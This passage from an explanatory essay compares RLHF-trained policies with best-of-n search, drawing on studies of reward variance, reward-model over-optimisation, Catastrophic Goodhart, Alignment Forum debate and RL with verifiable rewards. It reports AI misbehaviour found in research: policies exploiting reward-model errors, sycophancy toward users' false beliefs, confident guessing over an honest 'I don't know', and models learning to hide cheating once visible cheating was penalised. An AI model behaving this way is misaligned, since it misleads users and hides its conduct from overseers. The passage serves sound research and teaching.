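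A reference model might give a dull answer to a prompt 99.99% of the time, scoring 0, and an excellent one the rest of the time, scoring 5. The reward variance is then 0.0025, about 130 times lower than in the three-answer example. With $\beta=0.5$, however, $\pi^*$ would give the excellent answer 69% of the time, and the reference model's shortfall is 0.58. Measuring this shortfall by sampling fails on the same prompts as training does, because 1,000 samples from the reference model have a 90% chance of missing the excellent answer.

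Razin and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the "ground truth" in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from elsewhere. They made a sixth by compressing the ground-truth scores without changing their order, so it had perfect accuracy and low variance. All the reward models used a common scale.

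| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained half on the policy's answers | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained only on other answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Squeezed ground truth | 0.111 | 100% |
| Ground truth itself | 0.256 | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in each reward model's own score and 0.83 with the increase in ground-truth reward. Averaging variance with accuracy raised the second correlation to 0.94. Policies improved more slowly when trained with the squeezed reward model than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes, even training with the unaltered ground truth was less effective than training with some imperfect reward models. These correlations come from a handful of reward models,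 and the models' ranking can change with longer training, because ground-truth reward levels off sooner under an imperfect reward model and may then fall.

Best-of-n doesn't have this weakness, because the squeezed reward model would select exactly the same answers as the ground truth. The same reward model can therefore work very well for search but train a policy slowly.

A small shortfall can hide the difference between search and policy, but a win rate would show it. If the scores in the three-answer example shrink to 0, 0.1 and 0.2 while $\beta$ stays at 0.5, $\pi^*$ moves almost all the way back to the reference model, whose shortfall drops below 0.004. Best-of-4 still returns the same answers as before.

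### Policies that the network cannot express

More training doesn't help if no setting of the network's parameters produces $\pi^*$. Shi and colleagues analyse this case assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If the reward model is exact, RLHF still finds the best policy that the network can express, and the remaining loss is

$$\beta\,\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of policies available to the network. Search has no such limit, since it can pick any answer that the sampled model sometimes produces.

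A large language model can represent a huge range of distributions, so it may seem odd that it could fail here. The difficulty comes from writing one token at a time. Expanding $\pi^*$ token by token gives, for a partial text $s$ and a next token $a$,

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid s,a\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid s\big]}$$

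To choose the first word correctly, the policy has to estimate how well texts that begin with that word tend to turn out. For example, a reward model can check a finished palindrome by comparing its two halves, but the policy has to begin with letters that it can later reverse into sensible words. Tree search finds the consequences of a choice by exploring continuations, whereas a policy that answers immediately must already have them encoded in its parameters.

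Researchers haven't established how much of a real policy's shortfall comes from this limit. Shi and colleagues note that reward models are sometimes much smaller than policies, citing a published system with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy. The reward model might reach its limits first there. It would then disagree with people, but that wouldn't necessarily increase the policy's shortfall as measured by that reward model.

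### One network for every prompt

A network that could match $\pi^*$ on any single prompt might still not match it on all prompts at once. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud studied the same problem in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018). A variational autoencoder uses one network to infer the hidden causes of every data point, instead of fitting a separate approximation for each. They called the loss from sharing the network the *amortization gap*, and distinguished it from the loss that remains when each approximation is fitted separately but is too simple. In their experiments, much of the error came from the shared network.

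When a network trained with RLHF uses the same probabilities for different prompts, the loss can fall mostly on the rarer ones. Suppose prompts A and B have the same two possible answers, and the reference model gives each answer half the time. The reward model scores the first answer 1 and the second 0 on prompt A, and reverses the scores on prompt B. With $\beta=0.5$, the ideal policy gives the better answer 88% of the time on each prompt. If the network can't tell the prompts apart and they are equally common in training, the best compromise is 50–50, which falls 0.22 short of the optimal RLHF objective on each prompt. If A makes up 90% of the training prompts, the network gives the first answer 83% of the time, and the shortfall is 0.005 on A but 0.67 on B.

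The average shortfall in the unequal case is only 0.07, so a developer watching the training average would think the policy was close to optimal. Real networks can partly tell prompts apart, unlike the policy in this example, but using capacity on rare prompts still improves the objective very little. When a prompt is missing from training altogether, the policy also has to generalise to it.

### Jumps in the optimal policy

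Small changes in reward can also produce large changes in the best policy, which makes the target harder to learn. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses how the optimal policy depends on the reward function, first without any penalty. A small enough change in the rewards does not change the optimal policy if one action is clearly best, but if two actions are tied for best, an arbitrarily small change can make either of them the only optimal choice. A policy that picks evenly among $m$ tied actions can jump by $(m-1)/m$ in total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that two policies give to any set of actions.

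In the same analysis, the best achievable reward changes at most in proportion to the change in the rewards, so switching between near-tied answers lowers the reward model's score only slightly. A cliff alone therefore can't explain a large reward gap. It matters more to users, who may care a great deal about a difference that barely changes the score. If a reward model scores an honest "I don't know" at 1.50 and a confident guess at 1.51, the optimal policy without a penalty always guesses.

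Cliffs could still make training harder, because similar prompts may then have very different best answers, and a smooth network tends to blend them. Xu doesn't measure how this affects the shortfall. For empirical support, Xu mostly reinterprets other researchers' findings, such as models learning to hide cheating after training penalises visible cheating.

Regularisation removes the jump but makes the policy more random, as Xu proves for an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varying its answers. The KL penalty works in much the same way, but when it is light, a small change in score still changes the policy very sharply. Raising one answer's score by 0.1 multiplies its odds under $\pi^*$ by 1.2 at $\beta=0.5$ and by about 22,000 at $\beta=0.01$.

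### When judging is easier than writing

The palindrome is an example of the *generation–verification gap*, in which recognising a good answer takes a simpler procedure than producing one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* uses this gap to explain a puzzle about RLHF. A reward model adds no information to the human comparisons, so a developer might expect to do equally well by training the policy on them directly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this by raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The paper proves that, under idealised assumptions, both methods lead to the same policies when the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions.

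Its experiments contradicted this. They used Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. In the "online" version of DPO, the current policy generated 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and training used the top one as the preferred summary and the bottom one as the rejected summary. The reward model and ordinary DPO both started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same human comparisons. GPT-4o compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. The table gives the policies' win rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

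| Training | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from the DPO policy | 59.3 | 59.4 |

At 1.4 billion parameters, a second pass of ordinary DPO added 2.5 points, while a pass using the reward model's rankings added 9.6. The reward model had learned something from the comparisons that the policy hadn't. Low reward variance can't explain the gap, because both versions of DPO use only which answer ranked higher, not the raw scores.

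The paper's explanation is that people's taste in summaries follows a fairly simple rule, which a network can learn from limited data. Training against that rule narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple rule. DPO has to choose from all possible policies, most of which aren't optimal for any simple rule, so it needs more data to find a good one. Best-of-n results fit this account. Replacing a reward model as large as the policy with a much smaller one barely changed the win rate, and a larger one gave no visible improvement. A larger policy did better.

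If the explanation is right, online training's advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. The paper tested this in two ways on the 1.4B model. When summaries were limited to two words, online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the other test, the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human summary that the model couldn't see. Online training scored 0.352, against 0.354 for ordinary DPO.

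Both tests leave room for other explanations. A reward model has no access to the wording of a hidden summary, so it may have given poor guidance in the ROUGE-L test. The two-word test changed the source of the preferences as well as the length, since GPT-4o supplied the candidates, the rankings and the final verdicts. The paper presents its hypothesis as the only one of six that it failed to refute. It also acknowledges that the usual statistical argument for simple verifiers doesn't apply when the reward model is as large as the policy, so in that case the explanation relies on neural networks tending to need less data to learn simple functions.

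Shi and colleagues offer some theoretical support. They construct a task in which the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ samples, DPO's error is at least on the order of $d/n$, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity can reduce its error to the order of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. With 10,000 features, 10 of them relevant, and 20,000 samples, these are 0.5 and about 0.07, ignoring constant factors. They also describe a rival mechanism that does not depend on a difference in complexity. When the reward model and the policy are equally limited and both too weak, online DPO can beat either standard route because it collects comparisons on the current policy's answers.

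The Pythia results show that a policy can fail to learn usable information from the comparisons, even for the task it trained on. They don't show that RLHF misses as much, because these policies were trained with DPO, not against the reward model. The paper predicts a bigger advantage on tasks that need longer planning, such as agent tasks, but it didn't test any.

### Training the results of search into the policy

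Developers can choose what the policy learns from search. PPO with the KL penalty aims to minimise $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is the shortfall divided by $\beta$. This divergence penalises omissions only lightly. If a policy drops answers holding half of $\pi^*$'s probability and keeps the rest in proportion, its shortfall is $\beta\log 2$. At $\beta=0.05$ that is 0.035 points, so PPO puts little pressure on the policy to restore the missing answers.

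Fine-tuning the policy to imitate best-of-n winners reverses the direction of the divergence and minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{best-of-}n}\,\|\,\pi)$. This heavily penalises the policy for leaving out any answer that search sometimes returns, so the policy spreads its probability widely. A network that can't match the search exactly will give some probability to mediocre answers that lie between the good ones.

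Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, combined the two directions. They started from an exact formula for the probability that best-of-n returns answer $y$:

$$\pi_{\text{best-of-}n}(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\;p_{\le}(y)^{\,n-1}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{p_<(y)}{p_\le(y)}\right]^{i-1}$$

Here $p_<(y)$ is the probability that a random answer from the reference model scores lower than $y$, and $p_\le(y)$ is the probability that it scores no higher. In the three-answer example, the top answer has $p_\le=1$ and $p_<=0.95$. For $n=4$ the sum is 3.71, and multiplying by 0.05 gives 0.19, as in the table.

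Apart from the sum, which corrects for repeated answers, this is the $\pi^*$ of an ordinary RLHF problem with reward $\log p_\le(y)$ and $\beta=1/(n-1)$. Best-of-n therefore acts like KL-penalised training on the logarithm of an answer's rank. Moving from the 10th percentile to the 20th increases the reward as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th, so the method puts more weight on avoiding bad answers than on finding excellent ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes best-of-n more resistant to errors in the reward model.

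On a news summarisation task with $n=8$, training only to imitate the winners produced the lowest-ranked answers of the three versions tried. Training only on the reverse divergence produced higher-ranked answers. An equal mixture of the two ranked about as high as the reverse divergence alone and stayed closer to best-of-n in both directions of the divergence.

This training would take a lot of computation for large values of $n$, but best-of-2 applied to a best-of-2 policy is equivalent to best-of-4, so ten perfect rounds would reproduce best-of-1024. The practical algorithm, J-BOND, approximates this with one answer from the current policy and two from a slowly moving copy of it. The policy's answer receives a reward of $-\log 16$ if it scores below both of the copy's answers, and 0 otherwise. A median answer scores below both a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is $-\log 2$,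 the logarithm of its rank, $1/2$.

On Google's open model Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved higher reward at a given KL divergence than a standard reinforcement learning method did at any of four penalty strengths. Its reward also kept rising throughout training. This helps close the reward gap, but the comparison uses the reward model's scores, and continued training eventually risks over-optimisation.

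Developers who plan to keep using search after training need a policy that produces varied candidates. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, trained for *max@k*, the expected highest reward among $k$ answers. Their method gives each sampled answer the average of the maximum over all groups of $k$ that include it, up to a constant factor. If $k$ is 2 and three answers score 0, 1 and 2, their adjusted rewards are 1, 1 and 1.33. Ordinary training would favour the middle answer over the worst one, but max@k treats them alike, because neither raises the maximum of a group that contains the best answer.

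The experiments used programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests that a program passed. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open coding model, with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. On the CodeContests problems, ordinary GRPO raised the chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 21.1% to 25.7%. But it lowered the chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts from 54.1% to 51.6%, because it made some correct programs too rare for repeated sampling to find.

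Training for max@k reversed most of that damage. The average best score in 128 attempts rose from the original model's 0.710 to 0.718 on CodeContests, and from 0.619 to 0.710 on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. Single-attempt scores also improved, but the CodeContests score of 0.370 was below the best competing method's 0.394.

The loss of variety isn't inevitable, however. On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, four passes of ordinary GRPO with repeated updates on each batch scored 0.627 in 128 attempts, compared with 0.598 for the original model and 0.616 for one pass of max@k training. Unlike program tests, a learned reward model may give its highest scores to faulty answers, so a policy trained to produce a few extreme scores could supply search with more of those answers.

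### A case with an exact objective

Go's scoring rule has no errors, so the game can be used to test whether a gap can remain without them. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself. In each position, it ran a tree search guided by its network, then trained the network to predict the moves that the search had favoured. The improved network guided the next round of searches. This is amortised optimisation trained on the results of direct optimisation, much like the repeated rounds of BOND.

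*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search. The same network had a rating of 3,055 when it played the move it gave the highest probability, without looking ahead. A 400-point lead on the Elo scale means odds of about 10 to 1, so a 2,130-point lead implies odds of roughly 200,000 to 1. Search added this much even after the network had trained for 40 days on 29 million games.

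The network alone still had a rating close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 version that beat the European champion using search. Training had made a single network about as strong as an entire program with search had been two years earlier.

The rules of Go determine exactly who won, so errors in a learned objective can't account for the difference, although the search did rely on the network's estimates of unfinished positions. But Elo exaggerates the difference compared with the shortfall on a single prompt, because a game lasts a couple of hundred moves and one blunder can lose it, so small losses per move add up to near-certain defeat. Mistakes compound less in ordinary chat, which is consistent with the tiny gain that Liu and colleagues got from tree search on their chatbot. An agent's task is more like Go, because an early mistake can ruin everything that follows.

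## Comparing the policy with search on familiar prompts

AlphaGo Zero was clearly stronger with search than without it. The comparison was simple because both versions played the same game under the same exact scoring rule. Comparisons under a learned reward model are harder to judge. Researchers must choose what to hold equal, such as the distance from the reference model, the reward model's score or the computing power, and that choice can determine which method does better, even on prompts like those in training.

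### What to hold equal

Suppose a developer runs best-of-16 from the reference model and saves three copies of the policy during RL training. An independent judge rates the answers. The numbers are hypothetical, and the reference model scores zero on both scales.

| System | KL from reference | Reward model's score | Judge's rating | Generations per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
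| Best-of-16 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.99 | 16 |
| Policy, early | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Policy, middle | 4 | 1.3 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Policy, late | 25 | 3.3 | 1.39 | 1 |

At a KL of 1.8, search scores 0.99 and the policy scores 0.73. When both have a reward-model score of 1.3, they perform almost equally. With one generation per answer, search is equivalent to sampling from the reference model, and every copy of the policy outperforms it.

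The compute comparison also depends on how the developer counts training. If RL training used as much compute as generating 3 million answers, best-of-16 uses less compute overall until the developer has served 200,000 answers, because each served answer requires 15 extra generations.

Comparing the policy and search at equal KL divergence from the initial model shows which method gains more reward for the same amount of change. Comparing them at equal reward scores leaves no reward gap to measure, only whether one method's high scores are more trustworthy than the other's. A company choosing which method to deploy will care most about compute.

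### The gold reward model experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality changes under each method. Using human ratings to measure quality throughout optimisation would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used those labels to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n, and tracked the gold score.

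They plotted the gold score against $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and fitted a different curve to each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

These $\beta$s are fitted constants, unrelated to the KL penalty's coefficient. In both formulas, $\alpha$ sets the early gains and $\beta$ sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces them. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and the RL curve at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The RL formula probably fails very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

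The judge's ratings in the table above come from these formulas, with $\alpha_{\text{bon}}=1$, $\alpha_{\text{RL}}=0.6$ and both $\beta$s at 0.2. The same values give the following results at equal KL:

| KL | $n$ needed for that KL | Best-of-n quality | RL quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 25 | 200 billion | 0.00 | 1.39 |

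Search is ahead of RL until the KL reaches about 10, and RL is ahead after that. Search peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 samples. RL peaks at 1.48 at a KL of 55, which is too high for search to reach in practice.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then confirmed its predictions up to $n=60{,}000$, a KL of about 10. RL used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation or over-optimisation. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy's score instead of KL. RL at first needed a higher proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but its gold score later reached a higher peak.

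"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" concludes that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing different methods. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without changing the score from either the proxy or the gold reward model. A very small, well-targeted change can also alter behaviour a lot while adding little KL.

The downward bend in the curves needs explaining, because simple noise wouldn't produce it. If the proxy's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a fixed share of every extra point would be real:

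$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

Quality would then rise more slowly than the score but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after extra length stops helping.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced the problem, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

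### Later tests of the curves

The KL penalty's effect is still in doubt. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score, so for true quality it worked like stopping training early. They left it out of their other RL runs. In the accompanying forum post, *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, Gao warned that this result was sensitive to training settings and that he trusted it less than the others. In his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert instead writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL.

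In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in DPO and two related methods. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4's judgements instead of a gold score. Quality again rose and then fell as KL grew. With a loose KL constraint, most runs performed best after a quarter of the training data.

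The RL curve fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$, the form Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall looks more general than either method's exact formula. Rafailov and colleagues also found that policy size mattered more than it had in the gold-model experiment, with their 1-billion-parameter model over-optimising almost at once. But in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a smaller policy means a weaker reward model too.

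### The dispute over equal KL

In December 2022, Buck's post *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* prompted a long argument on the AI Alignment Forum about whether RL is riskier than search. The commenter davidad argued that it is. Human raters reward answers that look well reasoned, even when they are made up. Ordinary text that looks well reasoned tends to be well reasoned, and a language model learns that correlation. He argued that filtering a model's samples preserves the correlation, while RL puts pressure on the model to break it.

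Buck replied that with a KL penalty, the ideal policy only reweights the reference model's answers, and he saw no general reason for that to be worse than best-of-n. Which method does more damage at a given score depends on the joint distribution of scores and true quality.

Sam Marks, another commenter, offered a toy model in davidad's favour. It blends three components: one produces text that is true and persuasive, one produces text that is only true, and one produces text that is only persuasive. The judge measures only persuasiveness. Filtering for persuasive outputs also raises average truth, because some of the persuasive samples come from the first component. If RL can only adjust the blend, it puts all the weight on the most persuasive component, and average truth drops to zero if that is the third.

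The same toy model shows why search may be unable to match the RL policy. Marks roughly estimated that filtering needs on the order of $\exp(\mu^2)$ samples to be as persuasive, where $\mu$ is the third component's average. That is about 8,000 samples when $\mu$ is 3 and 9 million when it is 4. Marks doubted that his example explained over-optimisation in practice, since best-of-n over-optimises too. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, pointed out that the toy model cannot express the filtered distribution. He argued that, with a KL penalty, only a limit on what the model can express could produce the mismatch.

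The commenter LawrenceC then argued that search may seem safer than RL only because people never push it as far. RL regularly finds text that is 30 nats (natural-log units) or more from what the reference model would write, while nobody will ever run best-of-exp(30), which would take about $10^{13}$ draws. LawrenceC saw no clear reason to think best-of-exp(30) would be safe.

Erik Jenner answered that equal optimization pressure can still produce different results. In his example, a score $X$ and true quality $Y$ both follow bell curves and are positively correlated. Picking the highest $X$ from 1,000 pairs will usually also give a high $Y$. But someone could instead change the distribution so that $X$ is typically that high and $Y$ is unchanged. He thought RL might do this but filtering couldn't, and LawrenceC agreed.

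In Jenner's example, if $X$ and $Y$ have a correlation of 0.7, the best of 1,000 samples ranked by $X$ has an average $X$ of 3.2 standard deviations and an average $Y$ of 2.3. Raising the average of $X$ by 3.2 without changing the average of $Y$ requires a KL divergence of 10.3, compared with only 5.2 if $Y$ rises to 2.3. An ideal KL-penalised policy would therefore raise $Y$ as well, as Buck's argument implies. Jenner's worry applies when training falls short of that ideal, which it might for several reasons given in the previous section.

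Rohin Shah, on the other hand, expected filtering to suffer more than RL from failures at the extremes, because filtering can only raise the score by choosing more and more extreme samples, while RL can change how the model produces its answers. In the gold-model results, the two methods had similar gold scores at equal proxy scores. But davidad objected that his concern was how far raters' clicks depart from what a research group would conclude with unlimited time, and a gold model that stands in for the raters can't measure that.

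### Heavy-tailed reward errors

LawrenceC also gave an example in which a KL penalty does worse than a simple threshold. A million ordinary sentences have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the reward model scores one faulty sentence at 100,000. Picking at random among sentences that score above 99 returns the faulty one about once in 10,000 tries. A KL-penalised policy is very hard to tune in this case. With a penalty coefficient of 5,000, the ideal policy writes the faulty sentence over 99% of the time. At 10,000 that drops to about 2%, but the best ordinary sentence is only 1% more likely than the worst, so the policy has learned almost nothing. Best-of-$n$ can also fail, since a large enough $n$ will include the faulty sentence.

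Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They treat the score as true quality plus an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the reference model's scores have a heavy upper tail, some policies have arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. When the heavy tail comes from the error and true quality is light-tailed, such policies may be no better than the reference model.

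The proof uses a policy that gets extreme scores slightly more often than the reference model. Suppose the reference model exceeds a score of $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, and the new policy raises that probability to $10/t$. The average score rises by at least about 10 whatever the value of $t$, but the KL divergence from the reference model shrinks as $t$ grows, from about 0.08 at $t=1{,}000$ to about 0.00015 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$. At the larger value, the policy answers normally except once in 100,000 replies, when it writes something that receives an enormous, mistaken score.

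Search has a similar weakness in theory. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, selecting answers above an ever higher threshold eventually brings no gain in quality. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, both methods can raise quality without limit, provided that quality has no ceiling.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found little sign of heavy tails. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for token sequences that would get misleadingly high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL over 13 and gain only about 0.02 points, so this particular failure looks unlikely for reward models like those two. But light-tailed scores don't guarantee light-tailed errors, and Kwa and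 colleagues think errors in practice probably aren't independent of quality. The gold-model curves are also evidence against independence, because light-tailed, independent errors wouldn't normally make quality fall.

### Sycophancy under the same reward model

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied search and RL with the reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant released that year. *Sycophancy* means seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. For search, they drew up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. For RL, they measured sycophancy at different points during Claude 2's training.

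In one test, the model had to analyse a famous poem that the user had credited to the wrong poet. The model repeated the mistake less often as the number of best-of-n samples increased, but more often as RL training went on. RL also made the model's feedback on arguments depend more on whether the user liked them, while best-of-n made its factual answers depend less on the user's stated beliefs.

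The comparison is weaker evidence for davidad's view than it looks, because it held little constant besides the reward model. The starting models differed, Claude 2's training had its own mix of prompts, and Sharma and colleagues didn't match the two methods by KL or score. They conclude only that the effect of a reward model depends partly on how developers optimise against it. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before RL began, so earlier training had contributed. Studies disagree about where sycophancy starts. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one that found it in models with only pre-training and another that did not find it in such models from OpenAI.

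The reward model's errors also limited search. In another test, Sharma and colleagues told the sampling model to be sycophantic about common misconceptions and drew 4,096 answers for each one. For the hardest misconceptions, the answer the reward model scored highest was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge choosing from the same answers would have picked a sycophantic one about 25% of the time.

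### Many attempts with an exact checker

Developers now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains models on mathematics and programming problems using a program that marks each answer right or wrong. An exact checker removes most of the doubt about the reward. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training using *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. This equals the accuracy of best-of-k with a perfect judge.

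The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models solved more in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts per problem.

For example, suppose a starting model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. The average success rate in one attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the starting model almost always solves both, while the trained model never solves more than one.

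Yue and colleagues report that the trained models' solutions were already fairly likely under the starting model. They conclude that training made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Because lucky guesses can inflate pass@k in mathematics, they also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems. On GSM8K, the starting model produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems. Raising the trained model's randomness to match the starting model's didn't close the gap in pass@k, so loss of variety was only part of the cause.

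Yue and colleagues also measured how far the trained policy fell short of search. On held-out problems from the same source as the training set, they subtracted the trained policy's accuracy in one attempt from the starting model's pass@256. The difference was between 42.6 and 43.9 points, depending on the training algorithm. Because the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, this difference is also the reward gap between the trained policy and search from the starting model. The KL penalty can't explain this gap on familiar problems, because they had removed the penalty.

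The gap overstates what training could have achieved, because the checker has the correct answer, which the policy must work out. Without an answer key, a reward model would have to choose among the 256 attempts, and it would sometimes choose wrongly.

Other results complicate the claim that training narrows a model's abilities. In the experiments by Bagirov and colleagues described earlier, ordinary training lowered success over 128 attempts on one set of programming problems but raised it on another. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard training narrows abilities and attributes this to a lack of signal. If the model never solves a problem during training, there is no correct solution to reinforce. If the model makes eight attempts each time a problem comes up, a problem it solves once in 1,000 tries produces a correct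 answer on fewer than 1% of those occasions.

The paper argues that a curriculum, which controls the order or difficulty of training problems, can get past this limit. It tests whether the trained model solves problems that the starting model could not solve with the same large number of attempts. Both sides therefore accept large-$k$ results as the measure, but disagree about whether the limit comes from RL itself or from how developers usually run it.

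### What changes on a new prompt

None of this shows how either method behaves on unfamiliar prompts. In replies under the forum post, Gao listed three sources of error in RLHF: reward models and policies are less reliable outside their training data, the reward model fits its data imperfectly, and the data may not reflect what people want. The gold-model experiment covered the second. It also covered part of the first, because optimisation led to answers unlike the proxies' training data, but it didn't test new kinds of prompt.

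Matching the methods by KL on familiar prompts also doesn't keep them matched elsewhere. For long, open-ended answers, best-of-16 moves about 1.8 nats from the reference model on any prompt. A policy's KL is an average over the measured prompts, and it can be very different on a new one. The late policy in the first table has a KL of 25 on familiar prompts, where it beats best-of-16 by 1.39 to 0.99. If training barely affected its answers to some unfamiliar prompt, its KL there might be only 1. On the same curves, its quality would then be 0.60, below the 0.99 of best-of-16. But the reward model may also be less reliable on that prompt. If both $\beta$s tripled, best-of-16 would fall to 0.25 while the policy stayed at 0.60.

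## Comparing the policy with search on new kinds of prompt

To find out whether a wider reward gap on unfamiliar prompts comes from the policy or the reward model, researchers need to compare the policy with search on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts, and score the answers with both the reward model and an independent judge. An early direct comparison, from 2023, used both kinds of prompt but didn't report the training reward model's scores for the test answers.

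### Designing the comparison

Suppose a developer has trained a policy on everyday chat and wants to know how well it drafts contracts. The comparison takes four steps:

1. Choose contract prompts of a kind that was absent from RL training, and a set of familiar prompts. Check separately whether the human comparisons included contracts.
2. Draw several answers to each prompt from the policy, then run the same search, with the same $n$, on both sets.
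3. Score all the answers with the reward model that trained the policy.
4. Ask an independent judge to compare the policy's answers with the search's, without revealing which is which.

The scores show whether the policy falls further behind search on contracts than on familiar prompts. The judge's choices show whether the reward model can still rank answers correctly. Together they give four possible results:

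| | Judge agrees with the reward model's ranking | Judge disagrees with it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward gap is wider on new prompts** | The policy failed to transfer | The reward model is wrong, and the extra score isn't extra quality |
| **Reward gap is no wider** | The policy and the reward model both transferred | The reward model is wrong, and the gap gives no warning of it |

If the gap widens and the judge agrees with the reward model, the developer can add contract prompts to RL training. If the judge disagrees, adding them would teach the policy the reward model's mistakes. The judge also needs a fixed standard, such as a contract written by a lawyer, because one of two bad contracts will always win a direct comparison.

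A gap is *systematic* if its sign is stable across a category of prompts, beyond what sampling noise would produce. Search usually has a positive gap even on familiar prompts, so the test uses the sign of the *excess gap*, which is the average gap on new prompts minus the average on familiar ones. Suppose the gap averages 1.4 points on 200 contract prompts and 0.9 on 200 familiar ones, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.2. The excess gap is 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.8. With only 20 prompts of each kind, the interval would run from −0.3 to 1.3, and the developer couldn't tell whether the gap was any different on contracts.

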